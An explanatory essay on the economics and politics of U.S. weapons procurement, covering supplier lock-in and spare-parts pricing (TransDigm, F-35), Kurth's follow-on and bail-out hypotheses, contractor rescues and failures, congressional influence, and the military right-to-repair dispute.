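
Suppose the Air Force wants a new fighter and several firms offer designs. Until it chooses one, it can play the firms against each other. The winner then builds tooling that fits only this aircraft, trains people to use it, and accumulates drawings, software and test results, while the losers move their engineers to other projects. When the Air Force later wants an upgrade, the winner can begin at once, but a rival would first have to repeat years of work that the Air Force has already paid for. So the winner usually gets the upgrade, and then the spare parts and repairs.

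Parts makers compete in much the same way on a smaller scale. The Defense Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined TransDigm, a Cleveland supplier of specialized aircraft parts, in its *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021). Company officials told DoD OIG that several firms compete to supply a part while an aircraft is in development, which keeps profits low. The aircraft's manufacturer picks one of them, and that firm often becomes the only source from then on. A typical aircraft stays in production for 20 to 30 years and needs spares for another 25 to 30, so some parts sell for 45 to 60 years, with higher margins on the spares.

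In principle, a low price in the original competition can make up for high prices later. If three firms each expect to earn $30 million from spares, each should be willing to bid up to $30 million less for the original work, and the buyer comes out roughly even. But this works only if the bidders foresee the later profits and the buyer who gets the discount also pays for the spares. With aircraft parts, the aircraft manufacturer gets the discount, and a different buyer pays for the spares decades later.

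The Pentagon can protect itself by buying a weapon's technical data (its drawings and specifications) and the legal right to give them to another firm. A 1984 acquisition guide warned that the government could come to depend on a sole supplier for spares and advised officials to consider getting the data rights. After 2001 the department preferred to pay contractors for keeping a weapon working rather than for each part, and officials no longer gave much attention to who owned the data. A law for fiscal 2018 then required the department to negotiate a price for the data on major weapons before choosing the contractor.

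The timing in that law matters because a firm has to keep its price for the data low while it is still competing but can charge almost anything once it has won. Yet GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) reports that program staff still don't always plan properly to get the rights they need. The same problem lies behind the fight in Congress over the military's right to repair its own equipment, and it can arise with AI software once an agency has built its work around one company's model.

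### Hold-up can hurt either side

Economists call this danger hold-up. Once one side has made an investment that is useless elsewhere, the other can demand better terms, because the investor would waste that investment by walking away. In the bargaining formula, the buyer's fallback is now worth less, even though no firm has left the industry.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the supplier can then charge. Suppose a rival could make a battery charger for $1,000, but the Pentagon would first have to spend $200,000 testing and approving the rival's version. If it needs *n* chargers, switching to the rival costs

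1,000 + 200,000/*n*

dollars for each one. With an order for 2,000 chargers, that comes to $1,100, so the present supplier cannot charge much more than the rival would. With an order for 20, it comes to $11,000, and the present supplier can charge nearly eleven times the rival's price before switching pays. Small orders are therefore where lock-in bites hardest, which is awkward for a military that keeps old aircraft flying with small batches of parts.

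Lock-in can also hurt the contractor. In the competition for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, which became the F-22, each of two teams received a fixed-price contract worth $691 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each would have to spend another $400 million to $500 million of its own money, and that even the winner could not be sure of getting it back. A firm in that position cannot sell its design to anyone else until the Pentagon has bought it. If the Pentagon then cuts the order or presses for a lower price, the firm may do better to accept than to write off what it has spent.

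The government also has powers that ordinary customers lack. It reserves the right to break its contracts, including agreements on price, according to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972. Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that firms that expect this may spend less on their designs or not bid.

The Pentagon therefore has the most bargaining power while firms are still spending their own money to win the contract. The advantage then shifts to the contractor, whose position is strongest once the military depends on the weapon and needs parts for it.

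### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm has built its business on follow-on orders. It considers buying up to 400 companies a year, rejects most because their parts are not specialized enough, and usually buys two or three. It then encourages each new subsidiary to base prices on what customers are willing to pay rather than on what a part costs to make.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined 153 contracts for 107 TransDigm parts. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spare parts, awarded the contracts between January 2017 and June 2019. The auditors wrote that a buyer who cannot negotiate a reasonable price for such a part must pay what the company will accept or risk leaving weapons idle.

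The law gave these buyers little help. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act, contractors generally have to certify their costs on large contracts awarded without competition. But the threshold was $750,000 until July 2018, when it rose to $2 million, and more than 95% of TransDigm's Pentagon contracts were below it. Below the threshold, a buyer could ask for cost figures but could not require them. The agency asked for figures on 26 of the parts and got them for two. Buyers often had to compare the new price with what the military had paid before, so an earlier overcharge could make a new one look reasonable.

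The auditors, backed by a congressional request, did get cost figures for 152 of the 153 contracts. They counted any profit above 15% of cost as excess, and found $20.8 million of it on 150 contracts. The 153 contracts were worth $38.3 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*, so the Pentagon paid about twice what the auditors thought reasonable. The excess on individual contracts ranged from 2.8% to 3,850.6%, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021). An earlier audit, published in 2019, had found $16.1 million of excess profit in contracts worth $29.7 million. Auditors found excess profit on 46 of the 47 parts they reviewed for it, according to The Washington Times (2022).

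Price histories help to separate lock-in from the ordinary cost of making complicated parts. For 46 parts, the auditors could compare what the military paid within five years before and after TransDigm bought the manufacturer. The price of 44 rose at the first purchase under the new owner. Prices usually rise between purchases, but 31 of the 44 rose faster than they had before. The price of one battery charger had risen by an average of 2.3% a year for six and a half years, then rose by 60.4% in the year TransDigm took over. The auditors did not adjust for the cost of materials or economic conditions, which may explain some of the increases. But if the change of owner explains the rest, the previous owners had the same pricing power over the Pentagon and had not fully used it.

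TransDigm publicly rejected the findings, saying that the auditors had ignored real costs and had misleadingly calculated profit as a share of cost rather than of revenue. On the auditors' figures, the parts cost about $15 million to make and the profit was about $23 million, whether that is expressed as roughly 150% of cost or 60% of revenue. Missing costs would be a better objection, but they would have to exceed all the costs the auditors counted to bring the profit down to 15%.

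The company also said the Pentagon paid less than commercial customers did for similar parts. That may be true, but it doesn't show the price was competitive, because an airline with an old aircraft may also have no other supplier.

These commercial customers also weaken the Pentagon's bargaining position. Carril and Duggan suggested that large contractors hold their prices down for fear of offending a customer that provides most of their revenue. Of the 19 TransDigm subsidiaries in the audit, 13 made about a tenth of their sales or less directly to the Pentagon. They would have little to fear from a threat to withhold future business, and the Pentagon could hardly carry it out while it still needed the parts.

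The sums are tiny in a defense budget of hundreds of billions of dollars. But DoD OIG (2019) told a House committee that the problem was not limited to TransDigm, and its auditors had been reporting similar cases for more than two decades. The Pentagon's remedies were weak. It could ask for a voluntary refund, which TransDigm paid after the first audit. After the second, Representative Carolyn Maloney and Senator Charles Grassley (2022) wrote to the company about repayment. Pentagon officials had also sent Congress two proposals for stronger powers to obtain cost figures, but Congress left both out of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021.

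### Keeping the F-35 flying

Lock-in matters more with the F-35, the fighter that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly. Lockheed Martin builds and supports the aircraft, and Pratt & Whitney does the same for its engine. Keeping the American fleet in service until 2088 will cost an estimated $1.6 trillion.

The F-35 fleet has become less ready as it has grown. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time an aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%.

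GAO first warned in 2014 that the government lacked technical data it would need later. It recommended that the Pentagon work out which data it owned, which it needed and what they would cost. The Pentagon agreed, but twelve years later it had not fully done so. In 2023 GAO found that many projects to let military mechanics do more of the work had never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with the suppliers dragged on. In 2025 it found that mechanics could not repair some corrosion without the contractor's help. That year the Pentagon began a new plan to improve readiness, at an extra cost of about $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031. The plan addresses every major problem GAO had identified except access to technical data.

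The contractor's bargaining strength also shows in its bonuses. Between 2020 and 2023, Lockheed Martin could earn extra fees if enough F-35s could perform all their missions, but the contract set the thresholds well below what the services required. Officials in the F-35 program office told GAO this was partly because the contractor had a lot of leverage in the negotiations and partly because the services' requirements exceeded what contractors considered possible.

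The contract also allowed the two sides to adjust the readiness figures for problems outside the contractor's control, such as delays the services had caused. These adjustments lifted Lockheed Martin into a higher fee bracket in 19 of 39 performance periods. It collected more than $55 million in readiness fees, when it would have collected an estimated $30 million without the adjustments. GAO thought the individual adjustments followed the contract, so the fault lay in the terms the government had accepted. In 2024 the program office set an easier parts-supply target than in 2023 and paid out over $3 million. Officials said the arrangement was designed partly to keep the contractor engaged in talks on the next contract.

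Counting the fees for supplying parts, Lockheed Martin received about $114 million of a possible $269 million in those four years. Lock-in does not explain all of the decline in readiness. The program office blames the government's early decision to buy aircraft rather than fund spare parts and repair depots, and the Air Force says that some aircraft delivered in 2025 could not fly missions because their software was late.

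But some of the government's mistakes have deepened its dependence. It owns the F-35's spare parts until they are installed, yet it has no complete record of how many it has bought or where they are. When officials tried to count the parts in 2026, they relied on data from the contractors. According to GAO, the Pentagon has set up teams to plan the transfer of some support work from contractors to the services, but the government is not ready to run the supply system while it cannot count its own parts.

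### Kurth's hypotheses

The military depends on a firm that holds the data and the tools, but James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, argued that firms' need for work also shaped what the government bought. *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (Kurth, 1972) introduced the idea of a "follow-on imperative". A follow-on order is a new contract that goes to a firm as its current production line runs out of work. Kurth's companion hypothesis, the "bail-out imperative", was that the government helps large contractors in financial trouble.

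The follow-on hypothesis was unusually specific for a theory about the military-industrial complex. It predicted roughly when a new order would arrive, which factory would get it and what kind of weapon it would be. In the 1960s, for example, Lockheed's Georgia plant went from building the C-141 transport to the much larger C-5A, and the company's missile division went from Polaris to Poseidon. General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth finished the B-58 bomber and moved on to the F-111.

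Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested this idea against three others, using the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The others were, roughly, that the government bought weapons to meet a foreign threat (strategic), to satisfy a military service (bureaucratic) or to please voters (democratic). The need to keep production lines busy fitted many of the decisions. It did not easily fit the decision to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target (MIRV). Strategy and the wishes of the services seemed to explain that decision better. Kurth concluded that no single theory could account for American weapons buying.

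His caution was justified, because the pattern has innocent explanations. A factory that is running out of work can start sooner than a busy one, and its owners have good reason to bid low. A firm that has just built a large transport may also be the best choice to build a larger one. According to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, the services were preparing to order the B-1 bomber and a radar aircraft from mid-1971, in the middle of an aerospace slump. This timing fits Kurth's prediction, but the services had long postponed these weapons, and the winding down of the Vietnam War could also explain it.

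A fairer test would count how many of the production lines short of work got an order. Republic Aviation, on Long Island, is a case against Kurth's theory. It was building the F-105 fighter-bomber and, according to *The Jet Makers*, had staked its future on the F-111. When General Dynamics won that contract for its Fort Worth plant, Republic had nothing to follow the F-105, and Fairchild absorbed it. The same award is therefore evidence both for and against Kurth. When more factories need work than there are new weapons to build, some contracts will look like rescues whatever the government's motive.

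Cases from before Kurth's period do support the bail-out hypothesis. In 1947 Convair, later part of General Dynamics, was close to failure, and *The Jet Makers* credits its survival to the Air Force's purchase of the B-36 bomber. A federal loan kept Northrop going until the Air Force accepted its F-89 fighter for production. The best-known bail-out, however, came in 1971.

### The Lockheed guarantee

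Lockheed's troubles began with a contract that was supposed to prevent hold-up. In the 1960s, the Pentagon tried "total package procurement", which set a maximum price for both developing and producing a weapon while firms were still competing for the contract. Lockheed won the C-5A contract over Boeing and Douglas in 1965 by agreeing to build up to 115 of the aircraft for at most $2.3 billion. Time's *Lockheed's Rough Ride with Rolls-Royce* calls this a severe miscalculation. The Vietnam War pushed up costs throughout the industry, and the aircraft also had technical problems.

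By 1970, enforcing the fixed price of the C-5A might have bankrupted Lockheed, which also made the Pentagon's submarine missiles, so the Pentagon agreed to pay more. The settlement limited Lockheed's loss on the C-5A to $200 million and left the government to cover the remaining costs, while the Air Force took 81 aircraft. The fixed price had not removed the lock-in, because the government could not risk enforcing it.

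Lockheed was also developing an airliner, the L-1011, whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, collapsed in February 1971. Lockheed was itself locked in, because it had $652 million tied up in the L-1011 and could not afford to start again with another engine, according to Aviation Week's *Nearly 50 Years Apart, Lockheed Bailout Resonates During Boeing Crisis*. Even with the C-5A settlement, its liabilities exceeded its current assets by $38.5 million in the middle of that year.

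The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, so that the Treasury would repay the banks if the company could not. The House agreed by 192 votes to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government collected fees for the guarantee.

This was a bail-out of a leading contractor, as Kurth's hypothesis predicts, but it is not clear that Lockheed's weapons were the reason for it, since the guarantee saved an airliner. According to *The Jet Makers*, the government avoids bankrupting its suppliers because it might lose a source of weapons that it could not replace, and because it fears the economic damage of a large bankruptcy. The second reason applies to any big employer. In December 1979 Congress approved a much larger guarantee for Chrysler, which mainly made cars. Lockheed's guarantee also passed the Senate by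 only one vote, a narrower margin than the complex's largest member should have needed if the complex had been as powerful as some of its critics believed.

### The contractors that lost

Curtiss-Wright is the main case against the idea that the government looks after its big contractors. In 1945 it was the second-largest manufacturing company in the United States and a leading maker of fighters and aircraft engines. It stopped making aircraft in 1950, and its engine business then declined too. In *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement* (2000), the political scientist Eugene Gholz presented the company's decline as a challenge to military-industrial complex theory.

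Sapolsky and Gholz had made the argument a year earlier in *The Defense Monopoly*. They write that the Air Force and Navy grew tired of Curtiss-Wright's constant demands for larger subsidies and decided that it did not deserve new prime contracts. The company then kept finishing third or fourth in design competitions, even at the height of the Korean War buildup, when the services had plenty of money and could easily have found it an order.

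*The Jet Makers* has a different explanation. Curtiss-Wright's managers expected a postwar depression, hoarded cash and were slow to develop new designs, none of which the military bought. A new president from Ford then cut the engineering staff, which ended any hope of a better design. Both accounts can be true, since weak designs and a bad attitude would each give the military a reason to turn the firm down. On either account, the firm's size and wartime importance did not save it.

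But the Curtiss-Wright case is weaker evidence about bail-outs than about follow-on orders. The company was rich and never went bankrupt, so the government did not have to decide whether to rescue it. It also had about a dozen competitors, so the services could lose one aircraft maker and still buy aircraft from others. The lesson may not apply to a market with two or three sellers.

Sapolsky and Gholz conclude more broadly that a contractor survives by pleasing the service that buys from it. Pratt & Whitney's military engine business suffered in the early 1980s after the firm refused an Air Force request to make the F-16's engine more reliable. The Martin company's experience partly supports their conclusion. In 1949 Martin sided with the Navy in a dispute over the Air Force's B-36. Two years later it needed a federal loan, and the official in charge, Stuart Symington, refused. He had been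 secretary of the Air Force during the dispute. But President Truman overruled him, and Martin got the money.

By 1990 the Pentagon seemed ready to let contractors take losses. Many firms had agreed during the Reagan buildup to develop new weapons at fixed prices and were now losing a lot of money. When the Pentagon canceled a large Lockheed contract on punitive terms that year, the Los Angeles Times' *No Bailout Is Foreseen on Defense Pacts* described the cancellation as a warning to the whole industry.

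McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for the Navy, under a fixed-price contract. The plane was heavy, late and far over budget. In January 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money to rescue it, and the Navy canceled the contract. The government also demanded that the firms return about $1.35 billion it had paid them.

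So two of the largest contractors lost a program that the Navy badly wanted, which neither of Kurth's hypotheses would predict. The aftermath fits them better, because the government was more willing to cancel the program than to destroy the firm that would have to build the replacement. The Pentagon let the firms put off repayment, partly because it feared for their finances, and the lawsuit lasted until 2014, when they settled for $400 million in goods and services. In 1992 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas the contract to develop a larger version of its F/A-18 fighter, which took over much of the work intended for the A-12.

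### When keeping a line open is worth the money

Sapolsky and Gholz also think Kurth had the period wrong. In their view, the services dominated purchasing during the Cold War and could let a production line close when its product disappointed them. Once the Soviet threat had gone, influence shifted towards Congress, whose members cared more about jobs in their districts. Writing in 1999, they found that all eight military aircraft lines, all six large private warship yards and all five helicopter lines that were open at the end of the Cold War were still producing. The mergers had reduced the number of competitors but had not closed the factories, so the industry still had too much capacity.

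The first closures came much later. An article carried by the Peace Economy Project, a peace group, lists the Avondale shipyard in New Orleans as about to stop building warships and Boeing's C-17 transport line as due to close in 2015, and both did close. The article also lists Boeing's F-18 and F-15 lines in St. Louis as due to run out of orders in 2016 and 2018, but new orders kept both going into the 2020s.

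General Dynamics runs the Army's tank plant in Lima, Ohio, which had been upgrading M1 Abrams tanks. In 2012 the Army wanted to suspend the upgrades for about three years, until a better version of the tank was ready, and said this could save as much as $3 billion. Its chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, told Congress that the Army did not need the extra tanks. Congress still added more than $400 million over two years to keep the upgrades going.

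The tank line is better evidence for Kurth than most of his own cases. The military wanted the C-5A and the F-111, so nobody can tell whether the factory's need for work made any difference. The tank line was funded even though the Army, which would have to fight in the tanks, said it would rather spend the money on something else.

Defenders of the decision say the Army was taking too short a view. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the contractors, argues in *The Unseen Cost* (2009) that industry can lose capacity in weeks and need years to rebuild it. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* adds that skilled workers who leave are hard to win back and expensive to retrain. Contractors have an obvious interest in this argument, but it can still be right. In 2017, the Air Force estimated that restarting the F-22 line,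 which had closed about five years earlier, would require $7 billion to $10 billion in start-up costs alone.

Whether to keep a line open is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *K* be the cost of keeping it open through a gap in orders, minus whatever the extra weapons are worth to the military. Let *R* be the cost of restarting it, *D* the harm from having to wait, and *p* the chance that the military will need the line again. Keeping it open makes sense if

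*K* < *p*(*R* + *D*)

Suppose it costs $800 million to keep a production line open for four years, while restarting it would cost $1 billion and the delay would do another $200 million of harm. If the military is certain to need the line again, it should keep it open. If the chance is only one half, the expected cost of closing is $600 million, so it should close the line. A contractor can therefore make a persuasive case by talking about the cost of restarting, which is often large, and leaving out the probability that the line will be needed.

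For the F-22, *R* was so large that closing the line was a serious decision even if the Air Force was unlikely to want more. The Army fully expected to use the tank plant again, so *p* was close to one, but it had made its own estimate and still preferred to pause production. The Army was short of money and wanted the savings, so it may have underestimated the difficulty of reopening, but General Dynamics and the plant's supporters in Congress had at least as much reason to overestimate it.

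The government can also preserve the ability to build a weapon more cheaply by storing the tooling, paying a small team of engineers to stay, or looking for foreign customers. Sapolsky and Gholz propose that it buy out factories it will not need again and compensate the workers and towns. They argue that a single payment would cost less than years of unnecessary weapons, but they doubt that many members of Congress would support buyouts, because fighting to keep a plant open is better politics.

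Later tank orders support the plant's defenders less than they first seem to. The Army went on to order more upgraded tanks, and in 2022 Poland agreed to buy 250 new Abrams. But the Army had never proposed to close Lima for good, and under the Army's schedule the plant would have been working again several years before the Polish order.

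## Congress: local jobs, campaign money and lobbying

Congress kept the Army's tank line in Ohio running against the Army's wishes, and most accounts attribute this to the jobs there. Contractors can offer members of Congress campaign money as well as jobs for their constituents, and their lobbyists often know a program better than congressional staff do. Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to measure how much these influences matter. Their answers depend heavily on which decision they study: who wins a contract, whether a program survives, or what happens to its terms later.

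### What the three sides trade

The trades in Gordon Adams's iron triangle run roughly as follows.

| | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Military service | Contracts to the firm; testimony to the committee that it needs the weapon | Money; weapons; the firm's help in asking Congress for more |
| Committee members | A budget for the service; protection for the firm's program | Jobs at home; campaign money; expert advice |
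| Firm | Weapons; jobs in members' districts; contributions and expertise | Contracts; early word of what the service will want next |

None of this requires a bribe or even an explicit agreement. A member of Congress from a shipyard town asks for a seat on the armed services committee because his voters build ships. The Navy gives him special attention because he votes on its budget, and the shipyard contributes to his campaign to help keep him in office.

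The House Armed Services Committee's work on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, offers typical examples. As Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports, members considered more than 900 amendments in a 14-hour session in June 2026. They approved many of the changes to weapons programs in large packages, without debate. Jared Golden won an extra $500 million toward a second destroyer, a ship built at two yards, one of which is Bath Iron Works in his home state of Maine. Seth Moulton won $50 million for a new Army helicopter engine, which General Electric has been developing at its plant in Lynn, in his Massachusetts district.

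The military may well need the destroyer and the engine, so these amendments don't prove waste. Golden's amendment also took its money from other programs, including a tanker aircraft and support ships for submarines. It is therefore evidence that local interests shape what the Pentagon buys, but not that they increase its total spending.

### The F-35 map

A prime contractor can widen its support in Congress by spreading subcontracts across states. Lockheed Martin publishes a map showing how many F-35 suppliers and jobs each state has. In 2014, the company claimed 125,000 jobs in 46 states. That year, in *Promising the Sky*, William Hartung of the Center for International Policy, a longtime critic of the arms industry, estimated the true total at 50,000 to 60,000. Texas and California accounted for more than half of the jobs, and eleven of the 46 states had fewer than a dozen each.

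Much of the disagreement over the total concerns indirect jobs, such as those at a supplier's supplier or a restaurant near the factory. Analysts estimate these with a multiplier, and a generous multiplier can double the result. Both totals also leave out the jobs that the same money would have supported if the government had bought something else or cut taxes.

A dozen jobs in a state won't decide a Senate election, but lobbyists can mention the local company that provides them, and the senator can visit its factory. Still, the locations of the F-35's suppliers are weak evidence that Lockheed Martin chose them to win votes, because the work is most concentrated where the industry already had plants. Lockheed Martin assembles the aircraft in Fort Worth, Northrop Grumman builds the center of the fuselage in California, and Pratt & Whitney makes the engine in Connecticut.

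### Whether contracts follow votes

In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared the distribution of contracts and subcontracts with what one would expect if politicians were steering them. He found little evidence that members of Congress could direct a major contract to a favored firm, or that prime contractors picked subcontractors mainly to gain votes in Congress. The Pentagon's own criteria explained most awards. Politics mattered more in secondary ways, such as the timing of awards and members' eagerness to take credit for contracts they had done little to win.

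Mayer's findings are compatible with the case of the tank production line. The Pentagon chooses between designs on technical grounds and under formal rules, so members of Congress have few ways to intervene. But once a factory is running, they can defend it with a line in a budget bill. A study of contract awards will therefore miss much of Congress's influence.

The effect of committee seats is harder to study because cause can run in both directions. A seat may bring contracts to a state, but a state with a large aircraft industry also elects members who want the seat. In *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002), Barry Rundquist and Thomas Carsey tried to separate these effects using about three decades of data on military contracts by state. They tested whether committee seats predicted later contracts, after accounting for a state's existing contracts, and whether contracts predicted later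 seats. They found effects in both directions, and the gains from a seat depended partly on whether the member belonged to the majority party.

Knowing whether a committee seat or a contract came first helps, but it does not settle whether the seat caused the contract. A member who knows that a big program is coming to his state may seek the seat before the money arrives. A better test uses changes that have little to do with the state's own economy. When a committee chairman dies, retires or loses an election, the next member in line usually takes over. Lauren Cohen, Joshua Coval and Christopher Malloy studied such successions in *Do Powerful Politicians Cause Corporate Downsizing?* (2011) and found that the new chairman's state received 40% to 50% more in earmarks, which are sums that Congress assigns to particular projects. This is good evidence that a chairmanship brings federal money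 to a state, but the study covers federal spending in general, not just defense, and earmarks are the part of that spending that Congress controls most directly.

Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) measured how much a district depends on military money, whereas earlier work had measured how much it receives. A $100 million contract hardly matters to Los Angeles but may support half the jobs in a rural county. Thorpe traced how military production spread during and after the Second World War into less populated areas with few other industries. She found that members from heavily dependent districts were more likely to support military spending, even after she accounted for party and ideology.

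Stephen Cobb had earlier found little connection between defense money in a state and its senators' votes. His result may differ from hers because a whole state usually has other industries to rely on, and because he looked at votes on foreign policy as well as military questions.

Thorpe's evidence is the most relevant to the claim that the industry raises total spending, because the members she studied supported larger budgets, not just their own projects. But places with bases and arms factories also tend to have many veterans, and voters there may favor a strong military for reasons unrelated to local jobs. Adjusting for a member's ideology only partly accounts for this.

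### What campaign money buys

Contractors spend far more on lobbying than on campaigns. Defense companies spent about $2.5 billion on lobbying and $285 million on campaign contributions over the two decades to 2020, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles official disclosures. Lobbying averaged $125 million a year, about one dollar for every $9,000 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which comes to $1.14 trillion according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY '27 NDAA With 'Right to Repair' Reform*.

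In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics. Defense firms and their employees gave about $13 million in the 2000 election, they noted, while the government spent some $134 billion on military procurement. If contributions reliably bought even a small share of that spending, companies should have given much more. Most corporate political committees did not even give candidates the legal maximum.

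*Campaign Contributions, Access, and Government Contracting* (2011), by Christopher Witko, followed a sample of companies from 1979 to 2006. Those that gave more to federal candidates later won more contracts, even after Witko accounted for their earlier contracts.

Such a pattern is hard to interpret. Suppose ten members of Congress have shipyards in their districts and would vote for every ship regardless, while ten others would vote against. The shipyards give money to the first ten to help them keep their seats. A researcher would then find that every member who took the money voted for ships and nobody else did, although the money had changed no votes. Likewise, a company that expects to bid for more government work may start contributing before it wins any.

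When a party loses many House seats, it also loses committee places, and some of its members have to leave committees against their wishes. Their beliefs and districts stay much the same, but they have less influence over the industries the committee oversees. *Money in Exile* (2016), by Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer, finds that contributions from those industries then fall sharply. This means donors are not giving only because they agree with a member's views, and at least some of the money is meant to gain access to whoever holds the post.

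Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published a randomized experiment in 2016 on whether campaign donations improve access to Congress. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that the visitors were donors. Members of Congress or senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew. The experiment shows that donations can help people get meetings with senior officials, but it did not test whether those meetings changed votes, and the group was not a defense contractor.

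*Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on contracts. It examines what happened to connected companies when a local politician suddenly died or resigned, an event unlikely to reflect anything the company had done. It found that connected firms tended to bid low and later negotiate better terms, including more money and later deadlines, and that the effects were stronger for firms that had donated more. This is consistent with Mayer's results, because a firm that cannot get Congress to choose it can still benefit from a connection there after winning the contract, when the Pentagon cannot easily switch suppliers.

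### The fight over repairs

The dispute over the "right to repair" is a useful test of the industry's influence because the leaders of the military services and the main contractors' associations took opposite sides. The services want the manuals, drawings and software to fix their own equipment or pay someone else to do it. The manufacturers often own that information and earn money from the repairs.

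Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, repeats an example from Army Secretary Dan Driscoll in a letter to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a contractors' trade group. A broken control knob can ground a Black Hawk helicopter, but the manufacturer would not sell a replacement knob, so the Army had to buy a whole screen assembly for $47,000. Driscoll said the Army could make the knob for $15. That figure presumably leaves out the cost of designing and testing the part, but the Army would recover that cost after replacing very few knobs.

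Warren first got a repair provision into the Senate's NDAA in July 2024, when the Armed Services Committee approved it by 21 votes to 4, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Sheehy Push Armed Services Leaders in Congress* (2026). The provision did not become law. For fiscal 2026, she and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, wrote a stronger version. With some exceptions, it would have barred the Pentagon from signing a contract unless the company agreed to supply the data needed to operate and maintain the equipment.

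The Pentagon can already ask for repair data in any contract, but officials who want a weapon quickly, or have little money that year, are tempted to give up the data for a lower price or an earlier signature. A legal requirement would let them truthfully tell the contractor that they cannot sign without it. A sole supplier could still refuse, and the Pentagon would then have to use one of the law's exceptions or go without the weapon.

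The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed support for a right to repair. A group of 339 small businesses also urged Congress to act, partly because many of them wanted to sell parts or repairs to the military. The chief technology officer of Palantir, itself a large defense contractor, told the Senate that troops should be able to repair and modify their own equipment.

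The White House was less committed than the sponsors suggested. Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025) reports that the administration endorsed the "intent" of the Senate provision but wanted to refine the wording and protect the industry's intellectual property. The Pentagon's head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, praised a rival "data as a service" proposal in the House bill, under which contractors would give the military access to repair information without handing over a permanent copy. Critics compared it to a music subscription whose price can change. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warned that the information might be unavailable in wartime or if the company went out of business.

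NDIA, the Aerospace Industries Association and the Professional Services Council campaigned against the Senate version, and the first two had backed the industry's position in public articles. They argued that companies develop much of their technology with their own money and will not sell to the Pentagon if it can pass their designs to competitors. Warren asked NDIA to name the members that would stop selling to the Pentagon.

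The industry's argument is strongest for companies that sell mostly to civilians. They can stop selling to the military more easily than a Navy shipyard can, and they have more to lose by sharing repair data, because the same data may protect their commercial business. The lobbying records fit this distinction. Roth (2026), in *John Deere, Garmin, and Philips may have undermined military right to repair*, reports that John Deere, which makes tractors, spent more than $700,000 in the last quarter of 2025 on lobbying that covered the NDAA and three other repair bills. Philips, which makes medical equipment, spent more than $1 million on NDAA lobbying in the second half of 2025, and Garmin paid a firm $60,000. Military contractors such as RTX (formerly Raytheon), BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce also lobbied on repair or intellectual property.

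Those sums overstate the spending on this provision, because companies have to disclose which issues they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. John Deere's total included lobbying on bills about civilian repairs, and Philips may have lobbied on other parts of the long defense bill.

Both chambers passed military right-to-repair provisions in 2025, but the leaders who negotiated the final bill removed them in December. The Intercept's *Congress Quietly Kills Military "Right to Repair"* (2025) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the heads of the defense committees took part in the closed-door negotiations. Section 805 of the final act instead requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its technical data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calls this a compromise. According to Fox News, the Pentagon must also identify where it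 lacks data rights and whether the law or the contract is the cause. It may ask contractors for options when data are missing, but critics say the manufacturers can refuse.

An inventory is useful because GAO had been asking the Pentagon since 2014 to work out which F-35 data it owned. But it doesn't provide mechanics with the drawings that are missing.

Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Fox News that lobbyists had persuaded the committee leaders to drop the mandate. Their account is the most direct evidence of the industry's influence, but they were angry about the result. The industry clearly got most of what it wanted, though not the data-as-a-service plan, which the negotiators also removed. The record does not show how much lobbying contributed to this outcome. The House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers of Alabama, had said publicly in July that the law should protect companies'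 privately funded technology, so lobbyists may have changed his mind about the details or supported someone who already agreed with them.

### The second attempt

The dispute resumed in 2026, and contractors did worse in committee than before. Rogers's first draft of the House bill for fiscal 2027 offered an ombudsman for intellectual property and voluntary mediation, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported. In a letter from POGO (2026), a coalition called the draft a step backward in some respects and cited a survey in which 78.9% of voters supported letting troops repair their own equipment. The survey came from a trade association whose members want to sell parts to the military.

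Maggie Goodlander, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, then offered a much stronger amendment. Rogers objected that many companies would rather protect their intellectual property than work with the Pentagon. After about half an hour of debate, his committee adopted the amendment anyway by voice vote, which left no record of how individual members voted.

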